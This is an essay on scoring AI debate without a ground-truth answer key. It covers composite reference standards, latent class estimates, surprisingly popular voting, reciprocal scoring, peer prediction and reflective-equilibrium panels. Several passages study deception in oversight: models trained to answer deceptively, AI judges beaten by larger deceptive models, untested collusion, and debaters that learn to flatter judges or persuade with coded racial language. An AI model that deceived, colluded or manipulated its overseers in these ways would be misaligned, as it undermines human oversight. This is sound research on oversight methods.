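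Medicine still has no established procedure for replacing a reference standard. White, Langendam and colleagues screened 5,396 studies for their August 2026 review, *When and how to replace a new reference standard for medical tests*, and found only 13 that described how to establish a new reference standard. Six of the 13 established one for a specific condition, and five of those six combined several imperfect tests into a composite. An experimenter could build a composite answer key for debate too, but would have to leave out the debate's own verdicts, because including them would inflate debate's measured accuracy.

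### Adding a third source

Statisticians have also found ways to estimate the accuracy of several imperfect tests without knowing who is ill. Hui and Walter showed that two tests can be enough if researchers use both on two groups of people with different rates of disease. Each group provides three independent figures about how often the tests agree and disagree, making six in all. There are also six unknowns: the disease rate in each group and each test's false positive and false negative rates. The calculation works if each test's error rates are the same in both groups and the two tests' errors are independent.

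Hui and Walter applied this to two tuberculosis tests, using results for 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. They estimated that the older test missed 3.4% of infections and the newer one 3.1%. The researchers who ran the sanatorium study had estimated 3.0% and 3.3% directly, from 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture. The figures agree closely, but the check was not fully separate, because the direct estimates came from the same study as most of Hui and Walter's data. The assumption of independent errors was also risky, because both tests were skin tests on the arm. Hui and Walter thought it reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test.

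With three sources, one group of questions is enough, provided that each source is equally accurate whether the right answer is yes or no. The two-source formula needs the panel's accuracy as an input, and a third source lets the experimenter calculate it. Suppose debate, panel and a statistical model answer the same yes/no questions with these results:

- Debate and panel agree on 81.5%.
- Debate and model agree on 72.5%.
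- Panel and model agree on 67.5%.

Let *d*, *p* and *t* stand for twice the accuracy of debate, panel and model, minus 1, so that a coin toss has a value of 0 and a perfect source has a value of 1. If errors are independent, twice the agreement rate of two sources, minus 1, equals the product of their values:

*dp* = 0.63, *dt* = 0.45, *pt* = 0.35

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third leaves *d*² = 0.81, so *d* is 0.9 and debate's accuracy is 95%. In the same way, the panel's accuracy is 85% and the model's is 75%. (The equations would also hold if all three sources were wrong that often, so the experimenter has to assume that they are better than chance.)

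This answers the circularity objection because it shows that debate is more accurate than the panel without treating anyone's answers as correct. It works even if the third source is the least accurate of the three. But small errors in the agreement rates can noticeably change the estimate. If the panel and model had agreed on 65% of questions instead of 67.5%, debate's estimated accuracy would have been 99%. If they had agreed on 70%, it would have been 92%.

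Shared error is a more serious problem. If there were 400 questions, the three agreement rates would imply the following pattern of answers.

| Pattern of answers | Questions |
|---|---|
| All three agree | 243 |
| Model disagrees with debate and panel | 83 |
| Panel disagrees with debate and model | 47 |
| Debate disagrees with panel and model | 27 |

Debate and the panel disagree on the 74 questions in the last two rows of the table. If errors are independent, debate is right on about 57 of them, which makes it ten percentage points more accurate than the panel. But suppose debate and the model both rely on the same faulty economic statistics, and the panel is right on 37 of the 47 questions where it disagrees with both. If debate is right on 14 of the 27 questions where it disagrees with the other two, it is right on only 24 of the 74 and is 6.5 points less accurate than the panel. The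 agreement rates are the same in both cases.

Pepe and Janes (2005), in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, show that the three-source method can go badly wrong with real data. They applied it to three hearing tests given to 666 people and compared the estimates with a definitive test.

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impaired people detected, estimate | 84% | 76% | 90% |
| Impaired people detected, actual | 66% | 63% | 75% |
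| False alarms, estimate | 13% | 13% | 31% |
| False alarms, actual | 40% | 36% | 54% |

The method made every test look much more accurate than it was, because it treated agreement between tests as evidence of accuracy when some of that agreement came from shared mistakes. Among the 207 people whom all three tests classified as impaired, the method estimated that 99% were impaired, but the true figure was 63%.

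The researchers couldn't have detected the problem from the three sets of answers alone. Pepe and Janes point out that with only three tests, the data can't show whether errors are independent, and they strongly advise against using the method in that situation. Statisticians have since developed models that allow for correlated errors, and *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* (Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues, 2023) compares such models in simulations. But according to Pepe and Janes, even with four or more tests, the data usually can't show which model of the correlations is right, and different models can give very different estimates of accuracy.

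Anyone using the method for debate therefore needs a third source that is unlikely to share mistakes with either of the others. A second AI model is a poor choice because it learned from much of the same text as the debaters. A statistical forecast from raw customs records would be better for a question about imports, but it is hard to think of a suitable source for a question about fairness.

### What a vote leaves out

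The remaining methods are ways to find better answers within the panel. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, probably because Philadelphia is a large, historic city. The capital is Harrisburg, and the minority who said no probably knew this. Both groups were about equally confident, so weighting answers by confidence didn't change the result.

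The researchers also asked everyone to predict how the others would vote. People who said yes thought nearly everyone would agree with them, while people who said no expected to be outvoted. "No" therefore received more votes than the group as a whole had predicted. Prelec and colleagues call such an answer "surprisingly popular" and choose it over the majority's answer.

They explain why this works by imagining two possible worlds. Suppose 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60% would say yes if it weren't. People know these percentages but not which world they live in, so they predict a figure between the two. If they start out thinking the two worlds equally likely and treat their own opinion as evidence, their average prediction when Philadelphia isn't the capital will be about 73%. Only 60% actually say yes, so "no", the correct answer, is surprisingly popular.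 The votes alone couldn't show that "no" is correct, because most people say yes in both worlds.

Across 490 questions, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. It made 48% fewer errors on state capitals, its best result, and 14% fewer on general knowledge. The studies included dermatologists judging whether skin lesions were malignant and art professionals estimating the prices of twentieth-century artworks.

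The art professionals show how a panel's majority vote can be less accurate than its average member. They knew that most works sell for less than $30,000 and leaned toward low prices when they didn't recognize a piece. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of pricing it above $30,000, but the majority did so only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular method in effect required about 25% of the votes for a high price instead of 50%. If a debate valued such a work correctly, an experimenter who used the majority vote as the answer key would usually mark it wrong. An experimenter who used the surprisingly popular answer would mark it right more often.

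This extends what panel scoring can reward, but a limit remains. Prelec and colleagues say that the method can only be as good as the information its respondents have. If no physicist on a panel in 1880 had doubted the aether, their predictions about the vote would not have exposed the mistake. Members also need some idea of what their colleagues think. In MIT News' *Better wisdom from crowds*, the economist Aurelien Baillon points out that if every member predicts an even split, the surprisingly popular answer is just the majority's answer.

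Prelec and colleagues hope to extend the method to claims nobody can verify, such as what would have happened under a different policy. This extension seems reasonable when a minority has evidence that the majority lacks. It is less convincing when members disagree about liberty and equality, because a view can be more common than they expected without being more likely to be right.

The method doesn't transfer easily to panels of AI models. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) prove that, under their assumptions, a version of it is on average no better than a majority vote at distinguishing the right answer from wrong ones. They suggest that language models have less of the systematic bias that the method corrects in people. Their version also infers each model's predictions of the others' answers from how the models' answers correlate over many questions. A model therefore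 can't report that it predicts being outvoted on a particular question, which was the crucial information in the Philadelphia example.

Ai and colleagues propose an alternative, "inverse surprising popularity," which also uses correlations between the models' answers. They report that it consistently beat majority voting in their tests. Their main proof assumes that the models err independently once the right answer is fixed, but they extend their results to cases where this doesn't hold.

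### Asking forecasters to predict one another

Forecasters have little incentive to work hard on a question that will never resolve, because nobody can reward them for being right. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tried to solve this by dividing forecasters with strong records into separate teams and rewarding each person for predicting the other team's median forecast. If everyone expects the other team to research the question carefully and report its best estimate, each person's best strategy is to do the same.

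The researchers tested this on ten questions whose answers would be known within a month, on subjects such as COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. One group competed for prizes for accuracy, another competed for prizes for coming closest to a panel of superforecasters, and the third had no incentive to be accurate. On the main measure, the first two groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than the third. On a second measure, which also took the forecasters' uncertainty into account, the group predicting the superforecasters did slightly worse than the group competing on accuracy.

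Karger and colleagues then used reciprocal scoring on questions whose answers couldn't be checked. Two teams of a dozen strong forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 with no new policy, and how many would die if the government immediately adopted each of eleven policies or two combinations of them. The difference between the estimates is a forecast of the policy's causal effect, which an ordinary conditional forecast doesn't provide. The teams converged on recommendations that Karger and colleagues say hold up well in hindsight. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose using the same method for long-range questions about threats to humanity.

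People can also earn the reward without finding the truth. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters estimating how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They could all answer zero without thinking, all answer 100 million after a quick search, or all answer 500 million after serious modeling. Each result is stable, because anyone who changed their answer alone would lose the reward. If everyone knows that at least one of them will always do the serious modeling, only 500 million is stable.

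A forecaster who knows something that the other team doesn't also has a reason to ignore it. Karger and colleagues reply that large teams will usually find the same information. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5%. But one person who has read the article will hardly affect the team's median unless they can persuade the others that it matters. If they can't, the best-informed forecaster may score better by predicting everyone else's mistaken answer than by using what they know.

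Training debaters with reciprocal scoring would bring back the original problem, since it would reward them for predicting what a panel will say. The method is more useful for getting a panel to work hard on a question before experimenters compare the panel's answer with the debate's.

### Peer prediction for language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use a related idea to score AI models without an answer key. Several models answer the same question. A weaker model, which the researchers call the expert, estimates how likely one model is to give the answer it gave, first without help and then after reading another model's answer. The second model's score is

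log P(first model's answer, given the second model's answer) − log P(first model's answer)

If the expert's estimate rises from 20% to 60%, the second model scores about 1.1. If it falls to 10%, the score is about −0.7. Every model takes each role in turn. The method assumes that a well-informed and honest answer helps predict other people's answers, including their mistakes. Someone who has solved a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong.

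Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models and experts share the same starting beliefs about how answers are related, honest answering is an equilibrium, meaning that no model can raise its expected score by deceiving while the others stay honest. No other equilibrium gives any model a higher expected score. If their starting beliefs differ, honesty is still approximately the best policy when the pool of models and experts is large and varied enough.

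To test this, the researchers trained a model with eight billion parameters to give deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. Training it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores then recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert that produced the scores had only 135 million parameters. Peer prediction with this expert worked better than asking a model with seven billion parameters to judge the answers directly. In a separate test, AI judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models five to twenty times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold.

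These results are encouraging for scalable oversight, because the expert doesn't have to know which answer is right or resist a persuasive argument. An experimenter could use the scores to compare two versions of debate on questions with no answer key. But because the scores are only relative, they may indicate which version is more truthful but not how often either is right.

The proofs also don't cover models that collude, which Qiu and colleagues call a challenging problem. And the method rewards models for reporting what they believe, which may be false. If they all learned the same false claim from the same textbooks, each model's honest statement of it would help predict the others' answers and could earn a high score.

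## When considered human judgment is itself the standard

Later events, third sources and peer prediction are all ways of looking for an answer that is right whatever the panel thinks. Questions of value may have no such answer. Whether tall buildings near a station are fair to existing residents may depend only on what people would conclude if they knew the buildings' effects, heard every side and thought for long enough. On this view, human judgment after proper reflection determines the truth about fairness rather than serving as a substitute for it.

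### Judgment after reflection

Irving and Askell take a practical version of this position in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. They distinguish actions that humans consider good from actions that are good in some objective sense. Philosophers dispute whether objective goodness exists, and nobody can yet train an AI system to aim at it, so Irving and Askell work with what humans consider good.

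They don't want people's first reactions, though, because people have biases, lack relevant knowledge and can't think through a problem as large as designing the best transit system. The right answer may also depend on local custom. In a trust game, for example, one player hands money to another, who decides how much to return. Returning at least half may be correct in one community but not another. An outsider could learn the local rule by asking players how much someone *should* return, but not by asking how much most people do return.

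Irving and Askell therefore define alignment by the answer a person would give with no biases and no limits on knowledge or time. They call this "reflective equilibrium," a term philosophers generally use for a state in which a person's principles fit their judgments about particular cases. Someone may believe that a city should never force people out of their homes, and also that a city was right to evict a street's residents to build a hospital. One of those beliefs has to change, and the person reaches equilibrium when no such conflicts remain.

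It is unclear whether real people have a reflective equilibrium to reach. Irving and Askell cite Sugden's warning against picturing a human as a perfectly rational being inside an error-prone shell. If there is no rational being inside, removing the errors may not leave a single answer. Two people might settle on different views of the tall buildings because one heard the residents' case first and the other heard the future tenants' case first, and neither might ever find a reason to change their mind.

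### A computation too long to run

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) formalizes this idea mathematically. Its example is an AI system that drafts laws or contracts. Human judgment defines whether a passage is right, and every passage has to be right, since misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. But paying experts to read every line of every draft would be far too expensive.

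In one formal model, the task is a program *M* that can pause at any step and put a question *z* to an "oracle," a black box that represents human judgment and returns an answer *O*(*z*). The correct answer to a problem *x* is *M*ᴼ(*x*), the output the program would give if people answered every question it asked, though nobody has to run it in full.

Instead, two AI systems debate what the program's output would be. Both have learned to predict how people answer such questions, so they can work through the program without asking anyone. If one of them reports a false output, its account of the program must contain a false step, and its opponent can lead the judge to that step, much as Bob did in the argument about primes. A person then answers only the question asked at that step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the number of human judgments needed does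 not grow with the length of the program. If a contract required a million judgments at one minute each, a full-time reviewer would need about eight years to make them all, while a debate might need only a few minutes of that person's time.

On this definition, an AI exceeds the experts when it reaches a conclusion that human judgments support through a chain of reasoning too long for any human to follow. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say their results cover any problem whose solutions people could verify by "extremely extensive human reflection," but only if the AI systems can write out their reasoning in steps that people could have checked with enough care.

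UK AISI's sketch of a safety argument relies on a similar imaginary computation, in which human judges rule on every possible line of argument and counterargument. With ten possible replies at each of six turns, there would be a million lines to judge, and a debate follows only one. UK AISI hypothesizes that the result would be true for questions in AI research, rather than defining it as true, and lists ways the hypothesis could fail. For example, a debater might use the same word in different senses in different parts of an argument. If each judge sees only one part, every judgment could be sound and the conclusion still false.

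In a debate about values, "harm" could easily mean physical injury in one branch of the argument and any loss of comfort in another. A person who reflected on the whole argument would probably notice the change, so a million small judgments could each be correct and still not add up to that person's conclusion. The long computation that combines them could therefore be a bad model of reflective equilibrium.

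*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that debate theory lets human judgment define the correct answer. The paper's own model instead assumes that each statement is true or false independently of human judgment, and that the person checking it can make mistakes. The model excludes statements with no definite truth value, which may include most claims about fairness.

### Giving the panel more time

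If considered judgment is the standard, the circularity objection still applies to a panel that answers quickly. The panel is wrong whenever its members would change their answer on full reflection, and a debate that reaches the revised answer before they do is marked wrong. But experimenters can improve the panel's answers by giving the same people more time, facts and arguments. Irving and Askell suggest a similar way to find good judges, in which experimenters could compare the judges' verdicts with those of people who had longer to think.

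A reflective panel might first answer 100 yes/no questions in an afternoon. Its members would then study the questions for several weeks, with a library, specialists to consult and colleagues who disagree with them, and answer again. They might change 20 answers. Debates on the same questions, which the panel has not seen, might match 16 of the 20 new answers and 74 of the 80 unchanged ones.

| | Match with first answers | Match with considered answers |
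|---|---|---|
| Panel's first answers | 100% | 80% |
| Debate | 78% | 90% |

The debate appears to make 22 mistakes when scored against the panel's first answers, but ten when scored against its considered answers. The panel's first answers contain 20 mistakes when scored the same way, so the debate did better than the panel's first attempt by a standard the panel's members accept. This answers the objection as it applies to quick judgments.

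The considered answers then set a new, higher ceiling, because no debate can score better than they do. Experimenters could collect answers after a day, a week and three months. If the answers kept moving toward the debate's original verdicts, experimenters could reasonably expect them to move further with more time. If the answers moved back and forth, there might be no stable answer to approach.

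More time does not guarantee better judgment, since a group can spend weeks talking itself into a prejudice. Irving and Askell describe an experiment that suggests a way to check whether reflection helped. Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements with about 5,000 resumes, some under white-sounding names and some under African American-sounding ones. The name significantly changed the chance of a response even when the resumes were otherwise identical. Nobody knows which applicants deserved an interview, but most people agree that the name should not matter. If a panel's considered answers depended less on names than its first answers did, reflection would have reduced at least one error.

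### Reflection or persuasion

A reflective panel needs good arguments, and AI debaters may be the best source of them. But if the members read the debate before giving their considered answers, the debate influences the answers that experimenters use to score it. It may then score well because the debaters are right or because they are persuasive. Irving and Askell worry, for instance, that an AI system could learn to put policy arguments in coded racial language because people find it convincing.

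The result could also depend on which AI system the panel used. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next, giving more weight to overall consequences and less to individual rights. It also suggests that a chatbot that adopts its users' moral leanings will probably reinforce them. Two panels that used different versions might therefore reach different considered answers, each close to the advice its assistant gave.

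Experimenters could measure how much AI arguments sway a panel by dividing it at random into three groups. The first would get time, facts and arguments written by people. The second would also read AI arguments for "yes," and the third would also read AI arguments for "no." If 50% of the first group, 70% of the second and 30% of the third said yes, whoever chose the arguments could move the result by 40 percentage points. Agreement between a debate's outcome and a panel that had read the debate would then be very weak evidence for that outcome.

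Keeping AI arguments away from the panel avoids the problem, but the panel may then miss a consideration it needs and that only the AI system noticed. As a compromise, a neutral person could restate each new point in a plain sentence, such as "The plan would close the only pharmacy within walking distance." Members could then check the claim and decide how much it mattered without reading the AI system's prose. The AI system would still influence which points they considered, but its skill with words would have much less effect.

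### Ratings of AI moral advice

Experiments on moral advice show how hard it is to separate the quality of advice from its presentation. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) used 20 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. GPT-4 answered the same dilemmas after seeing one example of Appiah's writing, so that the styles would be similar. The researchers chose columns published after the model's release, so it could not have learned Appiah's answers in training.

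When participants saw both pieces of advice without knowing the sources, they found GPT-4's more useful in 57% of choices. Laypeople chose it 59.6% of the time, business students 51.3%, and a small group of academics and clergy with expertise in ethics 55.5%. Only the laypeople's preference was statistically significant. The expert group was so small that the true rate at which such experts prefer GPT-4's advice could plausibly be anywhere from about one-third to three-quarters.

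Earlier results point the same way. Meincke and colleagues report that Dillion and colleagues found laypeople rated GPT-4o's advice above Appiah's, though GPT-4o may have seen some of the columns in training. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni and colleagues, 2024), people rated GPT-4's moral reasoning above that of undergraduates. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* replies that GPT-4's advantage comes from its writing style.

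In a larger experiment by Meincke and colleagues, with 642 participants, labels alone changed which advice people preferred. Participants who knew which advice came from GPT-4 preferred it 46.8% of the time, while those who saw the same advice without labels preferred it 53.7% of the time. At least some participants were therefore responding to something other than the advice's merits.

These ratings are good evidence that people find AI moral advice at least as useful as a respected ethicist's, but much weaker evidence that the advice is morally better. Participants rated its usefulness, and a preference for GPT-4's version doesn't imply that Appiah reached the wrong conclusion, because both may have recommended the same thing. The researchers acknowledge that they could not separate the effect of the advice's substance from the effect of smooth, persuasive writing. The judgments were also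 quick, and the researchers discarded only responses that took less than 20 seconds. Reflective equilibrium requires people to consider objections and return to the question later. It would be more informative to ask the same participants again after a month, once they had read the best case against the advice they chose.

### How often the human oracle is wrong

Debate theory also has to allow for human mistakes. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) does this by considering only "robust" computations, whose output stays the same if a small fraction of the human answers change. This lets the paper replace the two debaters with a single AI system that has to prove its claim to an overseer, who spot-checks the human judgments it reports. If a conclusion rests on 10,000 human judgments and would stay the same if any 1% of them changed, a dishonest system has to misreport more than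 100 to reverse it. An overseer who has people check 300 of the judgments at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false report.

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) gives a more efficient method for the same kind of computation. The overseer saves the AI system's state and can return the system to that point to question it differently.

Robustness is a reasonable requirement because, as Chen and colleagues argue, a conclusion that a few human slips could overturn would not mean much. They suggest making fragile conclusions more robust by rephrasing questions or taking a majority vote among several people. As with any panel, voting helps with random slips but not with shared mistakes.

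*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) addresses mistakes that people share. Irving assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from a distribution μ, and that nobody knows which ones. He proposes a debate in which Alice argues for a claim and Bob argues against it. Bob may also overwrite human answers, as long as the questions he picks make up no more than a fraction ε of the total. If both debaters play perfectly, Alice can win only with an argument that survives every change Bob is allowed to make.

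An argument that a housing plan would do more good than harm might succeed if it rested on hundreds of separate effects, most of which could be wrong without changing the conclusion. It would fail if it rested on one judgment, such as that a newcomer's need for a cheap home outweighs a resident's attachment to a neighborhood, because Bob could reverse that judgment. Many arguments about values seem to depend on a few such judgments. On these questions, Irving's rule would protect people from being misled, but often by preventing the debate from establishing anything.

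The distribution of questions, μ, matters as much as the error rate, ε. People might be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally face, but trained debaters may ask very unusual ones. If half the debaters' questions came from that 1%, people would be wrong half the time. Irving notes that developers can see which questions trained debaters ask. Developers would still have to assume that people answer enough of those questions correctly.

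In a comment on Irving's post, Wei Dai asked how an experiment could establish ε when many of the questions have no ground truth to compare with the human answers. Since ε is the panel's error rate, this is again the problem of estimating a panel's accuracy. Wei Dai also doubted that many arguments would survive Bob's changes. In Wei Dai's analogy, an oracle knows whether any computer program will ever stop, and Alice and Bob are debating one program. The answers that bear on that program are a tiny fraction of all the oracle's answers, so Bob can overwrite them all. Alice then loses unless she can prove her claim without the oracle.

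Irving gave two replies to the question about ε. In some cases, people can get more accurate answers by using more resources, such as larger teams, more expertise and more time. Comparing quick answers with these gives some information about ε if developers also know μ, though Irving concedes that μ is hard to know. Where this isn't possible, developers could raise ε until the system stopped making useful progress on its task, then lower it slightly. Irving says this option "isn't amazing" but expects developers to need it for many safety settings.

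The first reply fits well with the idea that considered judgment is the standard. On that view, a human answer is wrong only if it differs from what people would say on further reflection, and a reflective panel measures that difference directly. If a slower team changed 15 of 500 quick answers, ε would be about 3%, plus any errors the slower team also missed. The second reply is much weaker because it shows how much human error a useful system can be designed to tolerate, but not how much there is. If the system remains useful only when ε is 2% or less, and people are wrong 5% of the time, the guarantee fails and the procedure does not reveal the failure.

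Roger Dearnaley, another commenter on Irving's post, thinks a single error rate is too simple. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or stressed, and many of those mistakes are more or less random, whereas manipulation produces mistakes in a predictable direction. A panel that is wrong 3% of the time because its members are tired is much safer than one that is wrong equally often because a debater has learned to flatter them.

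### Whether reflection can be mistaken

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone would think, even after unlimited reflection. On this view, a panel's considered answers are evidence about what is right, but they do not determine it.

*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (Schuster and Kilov, 2025) gives an example of how most people could be wrong, in a discussion of AI systems that learn from many people's moral judgments. Supporters hope these systems can learn from easy cases and then handle hard ones, as a face-recognition system trained on clear photographs can identify blurred ones. But a face-recognition system needs training photographs of the right people. If its trainers labeled many pictures of Barack Obama and hardly any of the former Australian prime minister Kevin Rudd, it may fail to recognize Rudd even in a clear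 photograph.

Schuster and Kilov think that some moral questions may be like Rudd's face. In their example, most people in a society mistakenly believe it is right to endanger the old to protect the young, perhaps because their culture glorifies youth. A system that learned from them would repeat the mistake. With faces, anyone can test the system on photographs of known people, and when two dermatologists disagree about a mole, a biopsy can settle it, but there is no similar test for a disputed moral judgment. Schuster and Kilov claim only that someone could reasonably think favoring the young is wrong, and would then have no reason to trust the system's judgment.

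A defender of reflective equilibrium can reply that glorifying youth is the sort of bias that reflection removes. That is plausible, and a good reason to prefer a slow panel to a quick one. But people might still hold the belief after considering every fact and argument for as long as they liked. A realist could still call it a mistake, while someone who takes reflection as the standard could not, and no experiment could show which of them was right. Irving and Askell point out that nobody can train an AI system on objective goodness, which explains why developers would use human judgment but doesn't show that human judgment is correct.

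For realists, then, the circularity objection still applies in full. A debate might reach a moral truth that even ideal human reflection would miss, and every possible human panel would mark it wrong.

### When reflection leaves people divided

People who reject realism face a different difficulty if reflection leads people to different answers. Irving and Askell expect this on some questions. Schuster and Kilov go further, following the philosopher John Rawls in treating reasonable moral disagreement as a permanent feature of diverse societies. Even experts in moral philosophy disagree about particular cases, general principles and the nature of morality.

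A medical ethicist trained MedEthEx, an early program, by scoring possible responses to a patient's situation against four duties: respecting the patient's autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and being just. The program needed one definite answer for each case, so it could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed. Schuster and Kilov observe that it could at best predict what its own trainer would say. Using a panel's majority vote as the answer key hides the same limitation, because it discards the minority's answers.

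Such disagreement is also why critics of Cotra's proposal doubted that sandwiching experiments on medical advice would teach researchers much about ethics. If the non-experts in an experiment mostly opposed abortion and the experts mostly supported access to it, the non-experts would succeed, by the rules of the experiment, if they trained a model to reject their own view. A layperson who ends up agreeing with doctors about medicine has probably learned something, but it is far from obvious that a non-expert who ends up agreeing with the experts about abortion has too.

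Experimenters could respond by using several answer keys. They might form one reflective panel of people who put liberty first and another of people who put equality first, then check whether a debate correctly identifies what each panel would conclude about a tax. This is a sensible test, and a debate that passed it would be useful to both groups, but it would not settle which tax a government should adopt.

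Irving and Askell suggest that an AI system which recognizes such a disagreement should look for an action that is reasonable on every view, or leave the matter to further human discussion. They think doing nothing is usually a safe fallback, though not always the best choice. Doing nothing may be safe when the alternative is a possible catastrophe, but in the dispute over tall buildings it favors one side, because the people who would have lived in them have to live somewhere else.

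Schuster and Kilov point out that people can have good reason to accept a decision they think is morally wrong, if they accept the way it was made. Their example is whether a history of substance abuse should affect a patient's place on an organ waiting list. If the public discussed the question and then voted, the losing side would have a political reason to accept the result. An AI system trained on many people's judgments about individual patients would not give them that reason, since the participants would not know what policy it would learn or how their answers had shaped it. Scoring a debate against a panel has much the same defect. Residents who lost their case would have no more say in the decision if the verdict matched the considered opinion of experts they had never chosen.
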